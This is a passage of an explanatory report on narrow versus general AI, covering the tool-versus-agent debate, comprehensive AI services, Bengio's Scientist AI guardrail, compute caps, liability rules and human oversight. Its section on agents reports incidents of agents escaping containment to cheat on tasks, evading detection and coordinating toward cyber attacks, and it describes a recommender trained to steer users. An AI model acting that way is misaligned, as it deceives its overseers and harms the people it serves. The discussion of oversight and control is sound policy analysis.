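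Waymo has moved in this direction. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the industry first used a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, but this became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models. One is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and which Waymo trained using Google's general model Gemini. It gives the driving system hints about scenes far outside its usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead.

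Waymo also uses general models to create rare events for testing. Companies usually train their simulators only on recordings from the road, which limits the situations they can simulate. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can prompt it to generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant, none of which they could easily film. This leaves fewer situations untested, but engineers still have to think of the situations, and Waymo accepts that finding every rare case is impossible.

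Other developers are trying similar methods. The chip company NVIDIA designed its driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) to handle the long tail of rare driving situations, building on earlier work with vision-language models. Robot makers are working with related models that turn images and instructions into movements. Brooks doubts that these models will soon produce skilful robots, because he thinks the training largely ignores forces and inertia. For example, a robot may be able to identify what a door handle is for but not sense how hard to pull it.

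General models fail unpredictably too. Waymo found that vision-language models are too slow and have too little sense of space to control a car in real time, so it leaves moment-to-moment driving to a faster system. It also warns that people find it hard to understand the decisions of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. A separate safety system checks every path the car proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it.

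Evidence from outside driving supports the reply, including the uneven results on the Remote Labor Index and the emergent misalignment of models fine-tuned on bad examples. A general model also has a long tail of rare situations, and because people use it for so many things, its developers are even less able to list them in advance. Kriuk argues that making models larger produces only "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks but still cannot change its structure to suit a new problem.

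Brooks goes too far in the same direction. In 2024 he wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", but the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 contradict this. He is more convincing when he makes the practical argument that language models need limits on what they can say and do, and that adding such limits often improves a product more than further training does. He cites coding assistants, which became much more useful as companies specialised them for one kind of work.

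The two sides have different kinds of evidence, but neither has figures for how many accidents general knowledge prevents and how many it causes, which would be the most useful evidence. Waymo's decision to pay for large models is good evidence that its engineers think they need them. But its account of its lessons learned gives no figure for how often hints from the Gemini-trained model help. The survey's case for reasoning is mainly an argument about why current methods fail.

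Waymo's design combines the narrow and general approaches. The car does one job within a stated domain, but part of its driving system has learned from a general model, so it is narrow in use but probably not in ability. This complicates the safety case for narrow AI, because protection against loss of control depends on narrow ability, while avoiding accidents on an open road may depend on broad knowledge. These two goals conflict much less in a warehouse or factory, where the owner can remove most surprises.

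Developers might reduce the conflict by putting only part of a general model's knowledge into the car. Waymo already trains smaller models, which can run on the car's own computers, to imitate larger ones. A small model that understood burning vehicles and hand signals but could not write computer code would be safer to put in thousands of cars than a general model. Developers would have to test it on tasks unrelated to driving to show that it lacked such other abilities.

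## Whether AI tools can stay tools under competition

Developers can limit what a system knows, as with a small driving model that cannot write code. They can also limit what it does, by having it advise people who then decide and act. In principle this would make even a very general system safer, because nothing would happen until a person chose to act. The main objection is that companies whose systems act by themselves will outcompete those whose systems only advise. People on both sides made fairly specific predictions between 2012 and 2019, and events have since tested several of them.

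### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012. It formed part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints it. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. They differ in the next step:

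- A tool displays the result, including what the best action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well.
- An agent carries out the best action.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He argued that nothing would lead the program to trick the driver, because it isn't designed to maximise anything by getting the driver to accept the route. A driverless taxi makes a similar calculation and then drives the route.

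Karnofsky thought a tool could be fully general, and that this should be the "default picture" of AGI, because nearly all existing software ran as a tool or easily could. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. He contrasted such a tool with the "oracle" some researchers imagined, a system with its own goals that people lock in a box and allow only to answer questions.

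Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend how to collect it, and people can let particular kinds of request through without approval once they have seen that those requests are safe. If someone built an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals, he thought the remedy was security measures, because anyone in that much of a hurry would probably ignore research on making agents safe.

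Commenters quickly pointed out that the separation that makes a tool possible also makes it easy to convert into a system that acts, since a programmer only has to replace the instruction to display the action with one to execute it. One commenter joked about a program that calculates how to achieve peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter. In the joke, only crickets are left two years later. Another predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," citing driverless cars, trading algorithms and autopilots.

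### The cost of waiting for a person

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a fuller reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

*p* is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If human review takes half of the original time and the machine's work takes the rest, *p* is 0.5. Even an infinitely fast machine then makes the whole task only 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times faster.

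Suppose a program takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to check it. As the program gets faster, the company gains more and more by dropping the check:

| Program's time | Total with review | Total without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 times |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 times |
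| 3 seconds | 5 minutes 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 101 times |

Gwern concludes that companies may replace the human reviewer with an AI system even if the system is worse in other respects. His example is high-frequency trading, where he thinks no firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so the Knight Capital losses did not surprise him much.

Human review can also add mistakes. When people first played chess with computer help, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse. It is harder to tell when a human reviewer stops being useful in a hospital or on a road than in chess, which is a closed system where programs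 are plainly stronger than people.

The calculation assumes that every decision waits for a person. If the reviewer checks only one decision in ten, the average review time falls to 30 seconds, and the process with the 30-second program takes one minute on average instead of five and a half. Hiring more reviewers lets a company make more decisions a day but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. A five-minute wait would ruin a trading firm but hardly matters to a surgeon planning an operation for next month. The pressure to remove people should therefore be greatest where decisions are frequent and urgent.

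Some of the pressure comes from customers and has little to do with speed. As Gwern points out, people who ask Google Maps for a route really want to be at their destination without driving.

### Learning by choosing

Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking, even if its only job is to answer questions. He uses "actions" broadly, to include choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from and which experiment to try next.

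An AI system that chooses its own experiments can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000°C at which a compound breaks down, to within one degree. A system that chooses each test can start at 500°C, see whether the compound survives, and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 10 tests. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures would typically need more than a thousand. The number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε) when the system chooses them and 1/ε when they are random.

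AI systems can also improve through practice. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict human players' moves, then had it play against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level. Gwern adds that programs trained only on records of human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would try them, because the records contain no examples of them.

These cases show that choosing is useful, but most of the choices have no effect outside the computer. AlphaGo could play against itself without affecting anyone. A language model can choose how long to reason and then give its answer to a person, who can ignore it. Karnofsky's tool could recommend the chemist's next test and wait for approval, although waiting would slow it down. Gwern's argument is more convincing for skills that depend on physical feedback, such as gripping an object. Random movements of a robot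 arm would almost never produce a successful grip to learn from, so the robot has to try its best guess and adjust based on the result.

### Whether agents can do worse than tools

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can use any strategy that a tool can, as well as others. Its best strategy must therefore be at least as good as the tool's.

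The logic is correct, but it applies to the best possible agent, which training may not produce. Gwern accepts part of this point. His proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof also compares performance but not risk. Suppose an agent earns a company £1,000 a day more than a tool would, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing £5 million of damage. The expected damage is £5,000 a day, so on average the agent leaves the world £4,000 a day worse off. If the damage falls on other people, the company still gains £1,000 a day, and a more careful rival loses business to it. An agent that fully accounted for the risk would hold back, but nobody can yet count on agents to do that. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award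 winner and one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks.

Tools have risks too. Gwern notes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that a summary of a plan may leave out its most important drawback. He also doubts that Google Maps is purely a tool. Its directions change the traffic it measures, and he assumes Google constantly tests different versions on users to increase usage. Such testing would reward the product for its effect on people, which Karnofsky's description excludes.

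YouTube is a clearer case. According to Gwern, its recommender used to predict the next video a user would watch, but YouTube replaced it with a system trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state". The new system still only recommended videos. A tool that leaves the action to people can therefore still be unsafe if its developers reward it for influencing those people.

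### Drexler's AI services

Karnofsky had in mind one very capable tool. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed instead that general ability could come from many systems that each do a bounded job. He called them comprehensive AI services.

Drexler's standard example is translation. Text goes in, a translation comes out, and the job is over. A translation system might need broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on translating. Other services would interpret requests, design products or test software. Because some services would develop new ones, the collection could eventually take on almost any task, although no single service could. The collection could include agents that carry out set tasks. Drexler thought a single general agent would add little value, and that anyone able to build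 one could more easily build services.

He also suggested that developers could address the problem of influence by training a system to predict how well a plan would work if someone followed it, without rewarding the system for getting people to follow it. He conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

Drexler accepted that companies and armies would come under pressure to let machines make tactical decisions, where reaction time matters. He saw little incentive to give up control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. He also thought people could supervise AI research without slowing it much. They would guide and monitor it from outside while machines tried out new algorithms, and get more closely involved when turning the results into products.

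This is a reasonable answer to Amdahl's law, but it depends on separating tactical decisions from strategic ones, and many small tactical decisions can add up to a strategic one. Knight Capital's program made only tactical decisions, yet they nearly bankrupted the firm.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) found Drexler's scheme of AI services plausible but questioned whether services would be enough. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from, so a system would need something like common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler replies that even this could be a service. The reviewer also wondered whether agents might be easier to train, perhaps by practising in simulated worlds. He questioned whether anyone could fully separate thinking from agency, since people constantly decide what to look at, what to read and whom to ask as they think.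 If services turned out to be less effective than agents, he expected pressure to build agents eventually.

Developers then turned to foundation models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that the report neglected them. The post's author had come away from the report picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. A comment under the post adds that the trend is towards one large system that acts as a unified whole.

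Drexler's definition fits this better than the picture does, because he defined services by what they do, whatever is inside them. A general model that only sorts insurance claims still provides a bounded service. Drexler also hoped that services could make AI safer by checking one another, but this works less well if the same model is behind all of them and makes the same mistakes in each.

### Scientist AI

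Bengio proposes a single general system but tries to prevent it from acquiring goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system, treats agency as a combination of means to act, pursuit of goals, and intelligence. It aims to maximise intelligence while limiting the other two.

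Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set two main requirements for training. The first is that the training data must distinguish facts from claims. If a web page says that a drug is safe, the system learns that someone made this claim and has to estimate separately whether it is true. This is meant to let the system explain what people say and want without copying their drives. The second requirement, which YouTube's recommender would fail, is that training must ignore what happens when people use the predictions, so that it never rewards the system for steering events.

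The finished predictor could then check other systems' actions. It would compare the odds of harm if an action goes ahead with the odds if it does not, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. It would block the action if

log(odds of harm with the action) − log(odds of harm without it) > *α*

where *α* is a limit chosen in advance. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01% without the action and 1% with it. The odds rise about a hundredfold, and the difference in natural logarithms is about 4.6. A limit of 2.3, which allows a tenfold rise, would block the action.

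In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to let a catastrophe through. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training would favour them. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues also state what converting text into facts and claims must achieve, but do not supply a finished method.

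The proof also doesn't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent. A programmer could use it to predict which of many actions is most likely to succeed, then have another program carry out that action. The paper expects designers to put any such agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each action for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining this kind of check with independent verification and operational controls.

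LawZero now has substantial backing but has not yet shown a working product. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, and in September LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini. Bengio and colleagues suggested such a guardrail in 2025, in case society built general agents despite the risks. An automatic guardrail would suit a competitive market better than human review because it could be much faster, but it would make agents safer to use rather than replace them.

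### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky's prediction held up at first. ChatGPT and its early rivals were far more general than earlier software, but they mostly answered questions and left the user to act. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one participant credited him with partly foreseeing this but thought Gwern was ultimately proving right, because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as possible.

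Events since then, including the launch of personal agents by OpenAI and Meta, support that judgement. Developers built these agents much as the commenters of 2012 expected, by giving a model that could already answer questions a way to act on its answers.

Gwern's prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. He expected tools to fall behind because they could not act or choose their own data. But general models gained much of their breadth from predicting text that people had already written, and developers later built agents from them. Reinforcement learning has since made the models much better at reasoning, which fits his argument, although people can still use those models only to answer questions.

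Agents have not driven out tools either. Google Maps still shows drivers a route, while Waymo, which belongs to the same parent company, sells rides in cars that choose a route and drive it. Both products have customers, so companies can go on selling tools. But this is little help to anyone who wants tools *instead of* agents, since the same company can sell both. Early chat models may have been tools mainly because they were too unreliable to act for long without help. If so, they show little about whether companies would hold back from selling agents that worked.

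It is unclear whether law could hold back what markets favour. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or even stop agents' adoption, but he expects the pressure to remain. Law can reduce that pressure by changing what is profitable. If every competitor has to keep human review, no company loses business by keeping it. If companies had to pay for the damage their agents caused, the agent that earned an extra £1,000 a day would cost its owner £4,000 a day on average. Competitors in countries without such laws would still have an advantage.

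Enforcement would depend on how many people can build a dangerous agent. One commenter in 2012 compared the hope of avoiding agents to asking scientists not to build the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such weapons need huge infrastructure and political will. An agent might need only the right information once computers were powerful enough. Training a leading model still takes enormous computing power, so governments can identify the few companies that do it. Turning an existing model into an agent is much harder to police because it can take only a short program. Governments might have more success where an agent has to deal with other institutions, for example by requiring banks to get a person's approval before making large payments.

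## Proposals to steer research towards narrow AI

A company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage against its competitors, so much depends on how far a proposal would compel them to hold back too. The mildest proposals call for researchers to choose different goals or companies to spend their money differently. The strictest call for governments to cap computing power and ban superintelligence, a system far better than people at most or all intellectual work. Even the strict proposals would allow some very general models.

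### Changing the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a bad target for the field. They blame it for worsening six problems, which they call traps:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different goals.
- **Bad science:** vague goals lead to claims that nobody can properly test.
- **Presumed neutrality:** researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical, although it is also political and ethical.
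- **Goal lottery:** luck or money decides which goals the field adopts.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** other disciplines and the people affected have little say.

Generality debt is most directly relevant to the case for narrow AI. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system advertised as able to do anything has no such conditions.

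Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. Funders could help by spreading computing resources across different approaches. Nothing would enforce these proposals, so a laboratory that wanted to build AGI could keep trying to.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that the field only needs a better definition of AGI, such as the levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed, modelled on the levels of driving automation. They concede that such work avoids some of the traps, but they think any single goal discourages variety and that the term "AGI" now attracts too much hype. If the field must have a shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is no more specific than AGI, and it would not redirect the companies they criticise, since OpenAI's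 charter already describes its aim as AGI that benefits all of humanity.

Goldfeder and colleagues would keep a single goal but have researchers instead measure how quickly a system learns new and useful skills. They reject definitions of AGI that are impossible to meet, are inconsistent or give no way to track progress. A list of everything a system should be able to do can't be used to track progress because the list never ends.

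One system might learn ten office tasks, taking a day for each, while another learns only protein design, in a week. Which one adapts faster by this measure depends on how much each task counts, and Goldfeder and his co-authors leave the definition of usefulness to others. The measure would also reward breadth, which makes it a poor way to keep AI narrow.

More practically, they ask for variety in research. They think the field has concentrated too heavily on models that produce text one fragment at a time, because errors build up as such models write. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. But the formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, and models' success on METR's longest tasks shows that they recover from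 many errors. The case for funding other designs does not depend on the formula, because a field that backs only one method loses a great deal if that method stops improving.

### Redirecting money and effort

Marcus wants technology companies to put more of their resources into specialised tools for science, medicine, technology and education. He cites a study by MIT's NANDA initiative in which 95% of companies that tried AI saw little or no return, and a forecast that AI companies' revenue would fall $800 billion short by the end of 2030. Technology companies would decide for themselves, under pressure only from investors and customers.

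These figures suggest that many buyers were disappointed with general tools in 2025. They do not show that specialised tools would have been profitable, since a company can also fail to profit from a tool because it never reorganised its work to use the tool well. Waymo, one of Marcus's positive examples, has since built part of its driving system with Google's general model Gemini. Marcus thinks AGI could change the world but objects to it as a near-term goal, partly because he considers language models the wrong route. Some of the money he wants to redirect could therefore go to research on other routes to AGI.

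### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has adopted some of this language as policy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, sets out a plan for very capable systems that tend to be specific to one domain and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He argues that a series of such systems would be easier to contain than one unlimited system. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft had already built the diagnostic system MAI-DxO.

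Even at the start, Suleyman's proposal did not clearly separate narrow AI from general AI. One of his examples is a companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and be productive, which covers more than one domain. Microsoft would also enforce the policy on itself. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to overcome this.

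In June 2026 Microsoft announced seven models, including specialised ones for transcription, speech and images, but the main one was a general reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that this model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion at a time. Professional raters compared it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 tasks across a wide range of uses and preferred Microsoft's model. Microsoft also trained it to read code, edit files, run tests and recover from its own mistakes, which are the skills of an agent.

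Microsoft specialises its models mostly by adapting general ones. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) says customers can train a model further on records of their staff's work. He reports that a version tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. Microsoft is also building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, which will own it and use it first in its own hospitals. Suleyman expects it to reach a level in medicine that general systems cannot match. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes the company's strategy as building its own leading models and tuning them for particular industries.

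These products are narrow in use, but the models underneath them probably keep broad abilities. The restrictions on autonomy are harder to see. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published in November, promotes cheaper models to customers who want to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". An agent that fixes software all night still has a bounded job, so this does not clearly break Suleyman's promise, but the promise is vague enough that it is hard to say what would. In September, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models, which could make the limits clearer.

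Companies could also agree on shared limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared measure in November 2026. Each laboratory would report how well its models predict the next fragment of text, with lower scores meaning better predictions, and none would go below an agreed score until safety monitoring had caught up. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Microsoft responded by reporting a score of 0.819 for its own base model.

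A limit of this kind would restrain general language models and leave a system such as AlphaFold alone, because it does not predict text. But the limit would apply to a model's score before developers add reasoning training and tools, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do. A company could also leave the agreement at any time.

### Legal limits

Aguirre proposes that governments limit the computation used to train and run AI models. Developers would have to report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Governments would prohibit anything above 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ a second. The cap on speed is meant to stop a system from thinking and acting much faster than people can follow.

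The total includes all the computation that contributed to a model's output. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁶ operations on a base model and 3 × 10²⁶ on further training, the result exceeds the cap, although neither stage does so alone. The total for a small model trained to imitate a large one also includes the large one's total. Without this rule, developers could get round the cap by splitting the work.

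Enforcement would rely on hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, so governments would have few companies to supervise. Each chip can hold a secret key that identifies it. Manufacturers could use this key to make chips connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. Inspectors could check how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be no more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

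Aguirre proposes that the US government first ask companies to pause training runs above the cap. Compulsory registration would follow within about a year. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that refused to join would lose access to the best chips.

Below the cap, the rules would depend on how many of three properties a system has: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

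| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
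| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. These rules would take years to pass, so Aguirre wants legislators to change liability law first. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for the harm those systems caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. A victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies involved, and executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this stricter standard by showing that their system is small, weak, narrow, passive or controllable.

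That last provision favours narrow AI most, because a company could reduce its legal risk by building a narrow system. The computing cap gives narrow AI much less of an advantage. Aguirre concedes that the cap is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless governments set it quite low.

Microsoft could still have built its latest base model under the cap, though it would have had to report it. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the model's initial training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. Aguirre's figures imply a top speed of about 10¹⁶ operations a second for chips of this generation. Running at that speed throughout, the processors would have performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or half the cap. At a more realistic 10¹⁵ a second, they would have used a twentieth of the cap. The cap would matter more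 in future, since Suleyman expects the computation used to train leading models to grow a thousandfold within three years.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the cap. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, after three years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what had previously taken about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring smaller and cheaper clusters of chips under supervision.

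The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, made a simpler demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would permit most general models. It does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how anyone would enforce the ban. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatories who would disagree about the details.

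### What researchers and the public want

Researchers tend to support the milder proposals. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research drew 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until people have full control of such systems.

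The 77% figure is weaker support for narrow AI than it seems. Few people would reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a general system could also have that balance. People also chose whether to respond, so the sample may not represent the field. The result on halting research is more informative because the question was about a specific policy with an obvious drawback.

The American public appears more willing to accept mandatory rules. A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 found that 64% thought developers should either not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or never build it, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 US adults earlier in 2025, about 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if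 AI developed more slowly.

Both polls suggest that a law slowing the most advanced AI would be popular in the United States. They are weaker evidence of support for narrow AI, because a person can want safety rules for general models and still enjoy using them.

### Lost benefits, rivals and unclear lines

Stopping short of AGI could mean losing valuable discoveries, but Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and that scientists with good tools could achieve most of what AGI promises. He accepts that some cures would take longer and considers this a real loss. He still favours waiting, because people can build AGI later if they learn how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

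Waiting would probably do more harm than he suggested in March 2025. General models have since produced major results in mathematics, such as the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a delayed cure would come too late for people who are dying now. Suppose a ten-year delay leads to a million extra deaths a year, or 10 million in total. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at one in a million should reject the delay, while someone who puts it at several per cent should accept it if waiting would remove even a modest part of the risk. People therefore disagree mostly about how large the risk is and whether a delay would reduce it.

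A country that limits its own AI companies might also fall behind rivals that do not. Aguirre argues in response that superintelligence would not give any country lasting power because nobody could control it. On that view, each government has its own reasons to hold back, and inspections only have to reassure it that others are doing the same. The American government could lift his proposed pause if other countries refused to take similar steps.

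Aguirre's proposal works only if the governments concerned share his view of the danger. A government that expects to control superintelligence has a strong motive to cheat, and Aguirre admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from building technology they badly want. Control over chips would delay a government that cheated, but the delay would get shorter as algorithms improve.

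Regulators would also struggle to define a narrow system. Aguirre's liability rules require that developers specifically designed and trained the system for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. An insurer with a fine-tuned claims model could argue that it trained the model for one job, while a victim's lawyer could point to the model's broad original training. Aguirre's definition of a passive system is stricter, because it requires the system's ability to act to be very limited even after modest modification. Requiring narrow systems to stay narrow after modest modification would settle many such cases, and the insurer's model would probably fail that test. Developers would also have to prove that they qualify, so doubtful cases would go against them.

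### Control at deployment

Other critics think these proposals intervene at the wrong stage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and deciding to adopt those products. In their view, most effects on society come only with adoption, so institutions have time to respond.

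Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing societies to limit harm and recover from it wherever it occurs. The same model can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They think drastic limits on development would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Inequality would then be one of its likely harms, and restricting AI to a few licensed companies could add to it.

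The argument is strong for ordinary uses. Hospitals, banks and employers already have regulators who understand their work and can judge a tool in its setting. The argument is weaker for dangers that arise before anyone releases a product, such as theft of a model or an agent that escapes its developer's control. The argument also depends on slow adoption. Meta's personal agent spread within weeks, although signing up for an agent is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one.

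Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aguirre less in practice than in outlook. His scheme puts no restrictions on training a system that is strong in only one of the three properties, and lets regulators decide for each such system whether its use requires a safety case. They disagree about the most capable general systems, for which Aguirre wants to require approval before training begins. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, so they see little reason to accept restrictions to protect against it.

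The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches, and El-Mhamdi and his co-authors complain that it restricts some specialised models more tightly than general ones. They are partly right. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications must manage risks, check its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The developer of a general model that could do the same sorting mainly has to document the model, summarise its training data and have a policy on copyright. Only developers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

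But the heavier duties depend on how a system is used, so a firm that turns a general model into a tool for sorting applications takes on the same duties as the maker of a specialised tool. The Act even favours some narrow systems by exempting software in the high-risk fields that performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into categories, unless it profiles people.

As of late 2026, the timetable also favours specialised systems. The duties on general models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, has until August 2028. The complaint will be stronger once those duties apply,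 especially for small companies that make one specialised product and cannot spread compliance costs across many.

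## Human oversight: its forms and when it improves decisions

Laws such as the AI Act rely on people to catch the mistakes of high-risk systems. People catch some of these mistakes, but they also overrule machines that were right, and their attention drifts when a machine rarely fails. Oversight makes decisions more accurate only if the overseer is good enough at telling the machine's mistakes from its correct answers, and that gets harder as machines improve.

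### Four forms of oversight

Suppose a government agency uses a program to decide who gets housing benefit. People could oversee it in four ways:

- Approval before action (a human in the loop): an official signs off every decision.
- Watching with power to intervene (a human on the loop): an official monitors the program's decisions and can stop it.
- Review afterwards: an auditor checks a sample of last month's decisions.
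- Appeal: an applicant whom the program turned down asks a person to reconsider.

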